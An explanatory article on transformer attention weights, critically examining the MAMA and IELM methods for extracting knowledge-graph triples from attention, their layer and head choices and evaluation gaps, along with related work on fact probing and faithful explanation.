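# Attention weights as evidence of factual knowledge and as explanation: last layer, averaged layers and averaged heads

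## What are attention weights, and how could a fact be read from them?

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes while it processes text. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one word draws on another when the network updates its representation of the first. Because the weights connect words with words, researchers have also used them to study the models. One use is to read facts out of a model. *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020) did this by following large weights from word to word, and had most success with weights from the last layer, averaged over that layer's parallel computations. Another use is to explain a model's output by pointing to the words with the largest weights, but researchers have disputed this practice since 2019.

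### Tokens, layers and the residual connection

A language model works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, the list has 768 numbers.

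The network then changes these vectors in a fixed sequence of steps called layers. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24. Lower layers come first, and the model computes its output from the last layer. The vector that represents a token after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, with the same computation at every position. In the original transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, developed for machine translation, a residual connection runs around each part: the network adds the part's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the hidden state *h* after layer ℓ is

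$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule from the first layer upwards in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and show that the hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. It gives each token's vector a direct route past every layer, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying such models, calls a "highway". Information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

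After eleven layers, the vector at the position of "Dylan" also holds whatever information attention has brought in from the rest of the sentence. A weight in layer 12 therefore connects two vectors that each mix information from different positions, so it can't be read simply as a link between the two words at those positions.

### How a head computes its weights

An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel inside a layer. The head multiplies each token's hidden state by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine the attention weight, which is how much the first token attends to the second. The value is what a token passes on to the tokens that attend to it.

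For token *i* and token *j*, the attention weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors, *d_k* is the number of entries in each, and the dot product *q · k* is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens that token *i* can attend to. This operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Dividing by √*d_k* keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d_k*, so without the division, vectors with more entries would give more extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the model.

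The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In this example, one head processes the three-token text "Dylan wrote songs" using query and key vectors of length 4, so √*d_k* is 2. The calculation below uses invented dot products to find the row of weights for the token "songs".

| Attended token | Dot product with the query of "songs" | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
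|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| wrote | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| songs | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "Dylan", (0, 2) for "wrote" and (1, 1) for "songs", the head's output at "songs" is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1), which is (0.755, 0.580). Another matrix converts this output to a vector of the same length as the hidden state, and the network adds that vector to the hidden state at "songs".

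"Dylan" has by far the largest weight in this row, but "wrote" accounts for most of the second number in the output because its value vector is longer. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source token is separate from the information the head moves. The weights record only the choice of token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, likewise warn that weights alone leave out the length of the vectors they multiply.

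"Dylan" and "wrote" also have their own rows. The three rows together form this head's attention matrix, the table of weights between all pairs of tokens in the text.

### BERT and GPT-type models

A model's type determines which cells of the matrix it can fill. BERT attends in both directions, so every token can draw on every other. Its main training task picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and has the model predict the originals from the text on both sides.

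GPT-type models learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to the tokens that follow. They set the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights exactly zero. Suppose the scaled scores for "wrote" are 1 for "Dylan", 1 for "wrote" itself and 2 for "songs". BERT's weights would be 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. In a GPT-type model, "songs" is masked and the weights would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1.

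Fact extraction can therefore use two weights for any pair of words in BERT, one in each direction, but only the weight from the later word back to the earlier one in a GPT-type model. Wang and colleagues used both BERT and GPT-2. Most of today's large assistants are GPT-type models with some changes to attention. Barez and colleagues list grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention. In the first, which Meta's Llama 3 uses, several heads share keys and values. The second, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, stores keys and values in compressed form. Both designs still compute a softmax over query-key products, so they also have attention weights to read.

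### One sentence, 144 matrices

BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single sentence yields 144 attention matrices. BERT-large, with 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, yields 384. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. At 128 tokens, each matrix holds 16,384 weights, and the 144 matrices together hold about 2.36 million.

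Measuring how strongly "songs" is tied to "Dylan" requires one number, but the model produces 144 attention weights for the pair. Getting from 144 to one involves two choices. The first is whether to use a single layer or combine several. The second is the reduction, the operation that turns many matrices into one, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum in every cell. If three heads give the pair weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, the mean is 0.30 and the maximum is 0.70. The architecture doesn't determine either choice. If anything, a reduction works against the design. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads so that it could draw on different positions for different kinds of information, which the averaging inside a single head would inhibit.

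A smaller decision is whether to keep the special markers at the start and end of BERT's input, which also receive weight. When a word is split into several tokens, the analyst also has to merge their weights. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues analysed for grammar, about 8% of words consisted of more than one token. They added up the weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still added up to 1.

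### Triples, stored facts and stated facts

Each fact is written as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Dylan, born in, Minnesota). The "head" of a triple is unrelated to an attention head. Large collections of triples, called knowledge graphs, are a standard way to store facts in a database. A triple could be read from attention by following the large weights from word to word. If they lead from "Dylan" through "born in" to "Minnesota", those words, in that order, state the fact.

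A language model can have access to a fact in two ways. A stated fact is written in the text the model is reading. A stored fact is one the model can produce when the preceding text does not state it, so the information must come from the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. The same fact can be both stated and stored.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models store facts. They counted a model as knowing a triple if it could fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it, such as "Dante was born in ___". They turned triples from several sources into such sentences and checked how highly each model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. Because another wording sometimes works better, they treated the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

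The scores can also be too high. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, cites evidence that BERT can predict answers from superficial cues in the wording. For example, BERT predicts that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian even when that is wrong (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*). A correct answer to a single blank is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact, and consistent answers across different wordings are stronger evidence.

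A follow-up study, *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), added passages of text before the same fill-in questions and measured how the predictions changed. Later work on larger models uses other names for the same distinction. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) calls output that follows from the input "contextual knowledge" and all other output "parametric knowledge", which therefore includes errors and inventions as well as stored facts.

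*KScope* (2025) compared nine language models with and without a supporting passage. In all four datasets, the passage raised the share of questions on which a model was consistently right. Yet models often ignore a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. So we cannot assume that a model uses a fact just because the passage states it.

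### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attention weights are also used to explain a model's answers. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the common practice, in which software draws the attention matrix as a grid of shaded cells, or as lines of varying thickness between words, and a person looks for the words that mattered. This is appealing because an attention weight, as Clark and colleagues wrote, "has a clear meaning", which is how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. That is correct for a single head in a single layer, but an explanation of the model's answer has to cover everything between that head and the output.

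Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which are often confused in discussions of explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never carried out.

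Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They add that perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simplifies, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

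### Three questions about the same weight

Suppose a model reads "Dylan was born in Minnesota. The state where Dylan was born is" and continues with "Minnesota". Suppose also that, at the last word of the prompt, some head gives a large weight to the earlier "Minnesota". One might want to learn three things from this.

One kind of fact that could be read from attention weights is which words in the text belong together. The weights can be compared directly with a linguist's annotation. Clark and colleagues did this for grammar, taking the other word with the largest weight as the attention head's prediction for each word.

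A second question is what facts the model has stored. Testing this requires deleting the first sentence and checking whether the model still outputs "Minnesota". If the text named an invented singer instead of Dylan, a model could still link the name to the birthplace without having stored anything about either.

The third is why the model gave its answer. A model that has stored Dylan's birthplace may still have copied the answer from the text, or it may have used what it had stored. Finding out requires ablation, which means removing or blocking part of the model or its input and observing whether the answer changes.

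## How were facts extracted from attention weights, and which layer worked best?

MAMA ("Match and Map"), a 2020 system by Wang and colleagues, first extracts triples from sentences by finding the strongest path of attention weights from one noun phrase to another. It then translates the triples into the vocabulary of an existing knowledge graph. In a tuning experiment with BERT-base, the last layer gave better triples than the mean of all layers, so Wang and colleagues used it for all their main results.

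### Finding the two entities

MAMA first uses spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, to split documents into sentences and mark the noun phrases in each. Every pair of noun phrases in a sentence is a possible head entity and tail entity. "Dylan was born in Minnesota" has one pair, and a sentence with five noun phrases has ten. MAMA uses the language model's attention weights only to find the relation, which is made up of the words that connect the two phrases.

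Wang and colleagues count needing no part-of-speech tags or grammatical parser as an advantage of their method over the older systems they compared it with, but this is true only of the search. The method finds noun phrases with spaCy, which uses its own parser, trained on sentences that people annotated.

The language model then processes the sentence once, with no extra training. MAMA averages the last layer's attention matrices (12 in BERT-base) cell by cell. It then merges the tokens of split words, which leaves one weight for each ordered pair of words.

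### Searching for the relation

If ten words stand between two noun phrases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which of them belong to the relation, even when their order is fixed. Scoring every choice would take too long in long sentences, so MAMA uses beam search, extending partial candidates one word at a time and keeping only the best six after each step.

The search has three actions. "Start" puts the head entity into the beam as a candidate with a score of 0. "Yield" finds the word with the largest attention weight to the last word added, appends it to the candidate, and adds that weight to the score. "Stop" closes the candidate once it reaches the tail entity.

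Wang, Liu and Song (2022), in *IELM*, a later paper that turns the method into a benchmark, work through "Dylan was born in Minnesota" with a beam of one and a single attention head:

| Step | Candidate | Weight added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dylan | none | 0 |
| 1 | Dylan, born | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Dylan, born in | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Dylan, born in, Minnesota | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The search skips "was" because "born" has a larger attention weight with "Dylan". Every word of the triple comes from the sentence, although Wang and colleagues describe the triples as knowledge stored in the model.

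Attention weights are never negative, so a detour through an extra word costs nothing in a plain sum. The example in the 2020 paper, "Dylan is a songwriter", happens to show the problem. It uses these weights:

| From | To "is" | To "a" | To "songwriter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| is | not searched | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a | not searched | not searched | 0.2 |

The path from "Dylan" through "is" to "songwriter" scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The longer path through "is" and "a" scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2, which is also 0.7. To penalise cumbersome triples, Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the triple:

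$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{m} A(w_{t-1}, w_t)$$

Here *w₀* is the head entity, *w_m* is the tail entity, *A* is the averaged attention matrix and *L* is the path length. If length means the number of words, the shorter path now scores 0.233 and the longer one 0.175, so (Dylan, is, songwriter) ranks higher.

The cells marked "not searched" keep the search from moving backwards. But some sentences state a fact in reverse order, such as one that names a vice president before the company, so MAMA runs the whole search a second time from right to left.

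### How can the search use GPT-2?

In the 2020 example, the query comes from "Dylan" and the key from "is", so the weight of 0.3 measures how much "Dylan" attends to a later word. BERT computes such weights, but GPT-2's mask sets them all to zero, so a left-to-right search that read these cells in GPT-2 would have no basis for choosing "is" over "a".

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, still gave the best scores on the factual datasets in both papers, so the search must work differently for GPT-2. It may read the mirror-image cell, which holds how much "is" attends back to "Dylan", or all of its triples may come from the right-to-left search. Wang and colleagues do not explain this in either paper.

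The choice could affect which words the search picks. Mirror-image cells come from different rows of the matrix, and in GPT-2 the weights in each row sum to 1 over a different number of words. In the songwriter sentence, "is" can attend to two words and "songwriter" to four. If both spread their attention evenly, "is" would give "Dylan" a weight of 0.5 and "songwriter" would give it 0.25, so the search would favour nearby words regardless of meaning. BERT's rows all cover the whole sentence, so they don't have this particular bias.

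### Three filters

The search returns a candidate for nearly any pair of noun phrases, related or not, so Wang and colleagues discard candidates that fail any of three tests.

The length-normalised score must exceed 0.005. Their example of a candidate that falls short is (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song), from a sentence in which the magazine praises a song. The cutoff is low, since if attention were spread evenly over a 20-word sentence, each weight would be 0.05, ten times the cutoff.

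The relation must occur with at least ten different pairs of entities across the collection of texts. This removes phrases that fit only one case, such as "signed to Sam Peckinpah's film". The words of the relation must also be next to each other in the sentence, which rules out fragments such as "wrote challenged". Wang and colleagues took the frequency and adjacency tests from ReVerb, an earlier extraction system based on linguistic patterns.

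### Mapping the triples to Wikidata

Wikidata is a large public knowledge graph in which each entity and relation has a fixed identifier. To compare a triple with Wikidata, MAMA must map "Dylan" to Bob Dylan and "is", when it links a person to a profession, to "occupation".

The system looks up each entity phrase in a dictionary of names and uses the surrounding words to choose between people or places that share a name. A separate program replaces pronouns with the names they refer to. To match relations, Wang and colleagues built a table of equivalent phrases. If MAMA joins many of the same entity pairs with "born in" that Wikidata joins with "place of birth", the two phrases probably mean the same thing. One of the three researchers then checked the top 15 phrases for each relation by hand, which took about a day. The search uses no human labels, but the scores depend on this hand-corrected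 table.

Triples without a full match also stay in the graph. They use Wikidata identifiers for the parts that match and wording from the sentence for the rest. In (Dylan, signed, Albert Grossman), both people receive identifiers, but the table has no Wikidata relation for "signed". In a manual check of 100 documents, 35.3% of these unmapped triples were true.

### Results on two collections of facts

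The first test used TAC KBP, a 2013 competition in which systems had to fill in missing details about people and organisations, such as employers or places of birth, from about 3.9 million documents. The second test used all of English Wikipedia and checked the extracted facts against about 27.4 million facts in Wikidata. Processing Wikipedia took about 48 hours on 20 servers with BERT-large and about 96 hours with GPT-2 XL.

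The main measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of extracted triples that are right, with recall, the share of right triples that the system finds. It is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and so stays low if either one is low. The two competitors in the table below, Stanford OpenIE and OpenIE 5.1, use linguistic patterns to extract triples. Wang and colleagues passed the output of every system through the same mapping stage. These are the TAC KBP results, in per cent:

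| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE 5.1 | 56.98 | 14.54 | 23.16 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 61.55 | 17.35 | 27.07 |
| MAMA with BERT-base | 61.57 | 18.79 | 28.79 |
| MAMA with BERT-large | 61.69 | 18.99 | 29.05 |
| MAMA with GPT-2 (smallest) | 61.62 | 18.17 | 28.07 |
| MAMA with GPT-2 medium | 62.10 | 18.65 | 28.69 |
| MAMA with GPT-2 large | 62.38 | 19.00 | 29.12 |
| MAMA with GPT-2 XL | 62.69 | 19.47 | 29.72 |

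MAMA's best version beat Stanford OpenIE by 2.65 points. The gap was wider on Wikidata, where MAMA reached an F1 of 22.39 with GPT-2 XL and 21.22 with BERT-large, compared with 16.77 for Stanford OpenIE. That is respectable for a method whose extraction step is not trained for the task, but every system missed more than 80% of the facts in both collections.

Model size had little effect on TAC KBP scores. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and scored 1.65 points higher. BERT did slightly better than GPT-2 models of similar size, mainly through higher recall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training task. GPT-2's masking may be another reason, since it leaves the search only one attention weight for each pair of words, while BERT has two.

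They also examined the errors in 100 Wikidata documents by hand. spaCy had marked the wrong noun phrase in 33.1% of the errors, and the table of relations lacked an entry in 18.3%. Another 23.8% were true facts counted as errors because Wikidata lacked them, such as Dylan's residence in Nashville. The remaining 24.8% involved a wrong or empty relation phrase, so only about a quarter of the counted errors concern the words that the attention search chose. The choice of layer can change F1 only through that search, so F1 is an insensitive measure for comparing layers.

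### IELM and the weak scores on CaRB

Two years later, in IELM, Wang and colleagues tested the same search on the TAC KBP and Wikidata collections, CaRB and Re-OIE2016. The last two are standard tests of open information extraction, which takes the wording of triples from the sentence instead of using a fixed list of relations. The F1 scores below include OpenIE4, which uses linguistic rules, and IMOJIE and OpenIE6, neural networks trained on examples of the task.

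| System | CaRB | Re-OIE2016 | TAC KBP | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford OpenIE | 23.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 16.8 |
| OpenIE4 | 48.8 | 68.3 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| IMOJIE | 53.5 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| OpenIE6 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 23.9 | 20.3 |
| Attention search, BERT-base | 19.7 | 29.4 | 28.8 | 23.7 |
| Attention search, BERT-large | 21.2 | 34.1 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Attention search, GPT-2 XL | 22.7 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 24.4 |

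The attention search ranked first on the factual datasets, but on CaRB all six language models scored between 19.7 and 22.7, less than half the score of the best trained systems. Lack of training can't fully explain this gap, because OpenIE4 reached 48.8 using rules.

Wang and colleagues note that their search covers only the words between the two noun phrases, but in 16.9% of the reference triples part of the relation lies elsewhere, as in "Born in Glasgow, Fisher is a graduate of the London Opera Centre". They also attribute about 30% of the errors in finding entities to spaCy, and suggest that the method needs a way to select the triples that matter.

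The scoring rules also explain part of the reversal. CaRB compares the wording of each triple with an annotator's version and penalises long extractions. TAC KBP has only 41 relations, and the table of equivalent phrases maps many wordings to the same relation, so "born in", "born at" and "hometown" all count as a person's city of birth.

The mapping can turn a poorly extracted relation into a correct fact. From a sentence that begins "Blake Edwards, a writer and director", the search took the comma as the relation, and the mapping produced the correct fact that Edwards's title was "writer". In another sample, from a sentence about a man who grew up in California, the word "in" was mapped to his state of residence. A system can score well on the factual datasets mainly by finding two entities that stand in a known relation. On CaRB it must also find the words that express the relation, and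 these have to come from the attention weights.

There are two more reasons for caution about the lead on the factual datasets. First, Wang and colleagues tuned their own settings on part of TAC KBP, but for the competing systems they used the confidence thresholds that worked best on Re-OIE2016. Second, the language models' Wikidata scores rose between the two papers, from 21.22 to 24.0 for BERT-large and from 22.39 to 24.4 for GPT-2 XL, while Stanford OpenIE stayed at 16.8. The 2022 paper describes an enlarged dictionary of names and a revised mapping of relations. Either could have raised the scores, but it would probably have changed Stanford OpenIE's score too.

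### Attention as a source of candidates

In *Zero-Shot Information Extraction as a Unified Text-to-Triple Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran the 2020 method with BERT-large on four other collections of sentences. Its F1 on OIE2016 was 36.6, compared with 67.0 for RnnOIE, a neural network trained for the task. The scores were closer on the three smaller collections: 54.3 for the 2020 method against 58.1 for RnnOIE, 32.9 against 28.3, and 33.0 against 34.5.

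The same paper introduced a stronger system, DeepEx. It lets the attention search extend outside the two noun phrases, then passes the candidates to a second model that ranks them. The ranking model was trained on 6.2 million Wikipedia sentences, paired with 11 million Wikidata triples, to match triples to sentences.

DeepEx reached an F1 of 72.3 on the OIE2016 development set. When Wang and colleagues removed the ranking model and ordered the candidates by attention score, F1 fell to 38.8. When they kept the ranking model but replaced the attention search with RnnOIE, F1 fell only to 66.0. The search evidently finds many correct triples, but attention scores alone are a poor way to rank them. The likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a large weight can connect words for reasons other than the relation between the two entities.

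### The comparison of layers and heads

The finding about the last layer comes from a parameter study in the appendix of the 2020 paper. Wang and colleagues used only BERT-base. They set aside a random 20% of the people and organisations in the TAC KBP queries for tuning, and measured F1 while changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their defaults.

| Setting | Options compared | Result | Default |
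|---|---|---|---|
| Beam size | Sizes up to 6 | Larger was better, with shrinking gains | 6 |
| Score threshold | Several values | Best at 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Different entity pairs per relation | Several values | Best at 10 | 10 |
| Layer | Last layer, mean of all layers | Last layer was better | Last layer |
| Reduction over heads | Mean, maximum | Mean was better | Mean |

Wang and colleagues show the scores for the layer and head comparisons only in charts, and give just the direction of each difference in the text. They attribute the layer result to the low-level linguistic content of lower layers, and the head result to tokens attending strongly to a few specific other tokens.

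Attention matrices were averaged over heads by default. One test compared the mean of BERT-base's 12 last-layer matrices with the mean of all 144 matrices in the model. Another used only the last layer and compared the mean of its 12 matrices with their maximum. No test combined the maximum with all layers.

### Weaknesses of the design

The fixed threshold is a problem for the comparison between averaging heads and taking their maximum. The maximum is never smaller than the mean, so switching to it can't lower a given path's score. Suppose 11 heads give a pair of words a weight of 0.001 and the twelfth gives it 0.040, for a mean of 0.00425. If every link in a four-word triple has these weights, its length-normalised score is about 0.003 with the mean, which fails the threshold of 0.005, and about 0.03 with the maximum, which passes easily.

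Taking the maximum thus lets weaker triples through the filter, and some of the maximum's disadvantage may come from this rather than from the reduction itself. A fairer test would have tuned the threshold separately for each reduction, or compared the two at an equal number of extracted triples. The threshold of 0.005 had worked best with the mean and the last layer as defaults, which favoured those settings in both comparisons.

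For layers, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. Each row of weights adds up to 1 in both the last layer and the mean of all layers. But some of each row's weight goes to BERT's special markers, and that share can differ from layer to layer. The same threshold may therefore be stricter for the last layer than for the mean, or the reverse.

A more serious gap is that the comparison tests no other layer by itself and includes layers 1 to 11 only in the mean. Even if layer 8, say, were the best of all, the last layer would still have won, provided that the weaker layers pulled the mean down far enough. Averaging could do harm even if all layers were equally good, because it dilutes a link that is strong in only one of them. The experiment therefore shows that the last layer is better than the mean of all layers, but not that it is the best layer.

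The sample was probably small as well. The official scoring of TAC KBP used 2,383 correct facts, of which BERT-base found about 450 (a recall of 18.79%). A fifth of the task would contain about 480 facts, and at the same recall the system would find about 90 of them. With 480 facts, sampling error alone gives recall a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Comparing two settings on the same documents is somewhat more precise, but a difference of about one point would still be weak evidence. Wang and colleagues report no repeated draws or error margins.

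They then applied the best-performing settings to BERT-large, which has twice as many layers, and to the GPT-2 models, which have a different training task and attention mask. They did not test whether the last layer was also the better choice for these models. The 2021 system took both settings from the 2020 study without comparing them with alternatives again.

In IELM, Wang and colleagues again report that the last layer and the mean did better, but this appears to be the 2020 experiment reprinted, with the same model, dataset, 20% share of entities and defaults. It therefore can't count as an independent replication. The 2022 paper's error analysis also repeats the 2020 shares of 33.1%, 18.3% and 23.8%, but assigns them to BERT-large instead of GPT-2 XL. Two models are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a per cent in three categories, so at least one of the attributions is probably wrong.

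## Do the extracted facts come from the model or from the sentence?

The published results are consistent with MAMA's facts coming from the sentence. Every word of a triple appears in the input, so the attention weights may show only which words belong together. Someone who had never heard of Dylan could extract (Dylan, born in, Minnesota) from "Dylan was born in Minnesota".

### The argument for stored facts

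Wang and colleagues call the attention matrices "the container of the knowledge" in a language model. On their account, training stores world knowledge in the model, and the search matches this knowledge with the facts in a sentence, so a high score means a good match. Their main evidence is that larger models scored higher, which they attribute to those models storing more knowledge.

Stored facts could affect what the model attends to. If "Dylan" and "Minnesota" often occurred together in the training text, the model may give larger attention weights along the path between them. But this explanation is hard to believe for some triples in the published samples of MAMA's output.

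From a TAC KBP sentence that begins "In 1953, she married Roald Dahl", MAMA extracted (She, married, Roald Dahl). It then used the competition's annotations to identify "she" as the actress Patricia Neal. From another sentence, which begins "Upon his release he went into exile in India", it extracted (His Release, exile, India). It used the annotations and the table of relations to turn this into a correct fact about where the Nepalese politician Girija Prasad Koirala had lived. A model might work out who "she" is from the mention of Dahl, but it can't have stored a fact about an entity called "his release".

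### Does the effect of model size support it?

Larger models also handle grammar better, so they could score higher without using any stored facts. The four datasets in IELM allow a rough check. CaRB and Re-OIE2016 compare triples with annotators' versions of what the sentence states, so stored facts should help little there. If larger models owed their lead to stored facts, size should matter more on TAC KBP and Wikidata. These are the F1 scores that Wang and colleagues report:

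| Dataset | BERT-base to BERT-large | Smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| CaRB | 19.7 to 21.2 (+1.5) | 21.3 to 22.7 (+1.4) |
| Re-OIE2016 | 29.4 to 34.1 (+4.7) | 30.3 to 35.0 (+4.7) |
| TAC KBP | 28.8 to 29.1 (+0.3) | 28.1 to 29.7 (+1.6) |
| Wikidata | 23.7 to 24.0 (+0.3) | 23.2 to 24.4 (+1.2) |

Model size made the biggest difference on Re-OIE2016, where extractions are judged only against the sentence. F1 gains aren't directly comparable across datasets, and the table of equivalent phrases hides some differences between models on the factual datasets. Still, better sentence parsing would produce the same pattern, so the size trend doesn't separately support the claim about stored facts.

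### Three controls that would decide

One control is to run the same search on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its F1 would show how much of the result comes from spaCy, the filters and the mapping. It might be higher than one would expect, because of the scoring rule. Suppose that attention is perfectly even across the five words of "Dylan was born in Minnesota", so that every weight is 0.2:

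| Relation | Sum of weights | Words in the triple | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| born in | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| was born in | 0.8 | 5 | 0.16 |

With even attention, the longest path always gets the highest score. The mapping stage then removes auxiliary verbs such as "was", which leaves a correct birthplace fact. In longer sentences, this would pick up every word between the two noun phrases, and the frequency filter would discard most of the results. An untrained model would therefore probably find some short, common facts and miss the rest.

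Training teaches a model both grammar and facts, so a gap between the trained and untrained models would not show which of them mattered. Testing false sentences could separate their effects. If the weights reflect only the sentence, "Dylan was born in Paris" should yield (Dylan, born in, Paris) with about the same score as the true version would get. If the search matches the sentence against facts stored in the model, the false version should score lower.

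A single pair of sentences isn't enough, because "Paris" may attract more or less attention than "Minnesota" for unrelated reasons. Adding someone who was born in Paris, such as the singer Édith Piaf, removes this problem. With *s* as the score of the birthplace triple, the quantity to measure is

$$D = [s(\text{Dylan, Minnesota}) + s(\text{Piaf, Paris})] - [s(\text{Dylan, Paris}) + s(\text{Piaf, Minnesota})]$$

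Each name and each place appears once on each side of the subtraction, so their individual effects largely cancel. If *D* were reliably above zero across many such sets, the weights would depend on which person goes with which place. That dependence could still reflect a loose association between "Piaf" and "Paris" instead of a stored birthplace, so the experiment should also include false relations, such as "Piaf never visited Paris".

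The remaining control uses invented names, because a model can't have stored facts about people who don't exist. If the search did as well on invented people as on real ones, it wouldn't need stored facts. The invented names should split into about as many tokens as the real ones, since MAMA has to merge the weights of split words.

Wang and colleagues report none of these controls in the 2020 paper, so its scores can't be used to separate facts stored in the model from skill at extracting facts from sentences. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) distinguish between using language models as knowledge bases and a "softer" option, using them to help build knowledge bases. On present evidence, MAMA belongs in the second category, since it helps to build a knowledge base from text.

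### Filling in the blank

The fill-in-the-blank test of Petroni and colleagues leaves the answer out of the text. Their facts came from four sources. Google-RE covers places and dates of birth and places of death, T-REx covers 41 Wikidata relations, and ConceptNet covers common-sense facts such as what birds have. For the fourth, they rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as sentences with a blank.

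Petroni and colleagues report the percentage of blanks for which a system ranked the right word first:

| Source | Facts | Most frequent answer | Relation extractor | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | not tested | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | not tested | not tested | 17.4 |

BERT-large did about as well as the trained relation extractor, even though only the extractor received sentences stating the facts and help identifying the entities. BERT-large was best at relations with a single answer on each side, such as capitals, where it got 74.5% right. It got 24.3% right on relations where both sides can have several answers. On SQuAD, a question-answering system that could search for relevant articles reached 37.5%.

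The "most frequent answer" column gives the score for answering every question about a relation with that relation's most common answer. On T-REx this score is 22.0%, about two-thirds of BERT-large's. BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome first and Florence second, with almost equal probabilities, as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

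### How much of the success comes from the prompt?

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much of BERT-large's success came from lucky guessing. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as T-REx, but every answer to a relation is equally common. The five most common answers to a relation cover on average 48% of the questions in T-REx and 7.8% in WIKI-UNI.

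BERT-large's five most common predictions covered 58% of the questions on T-REx and still covered 52% on WIKI-UNI, while the share of right answers fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distributions of answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. Much of what looks like recall is therefore a guess based on the wording of the question, whatever the subject.

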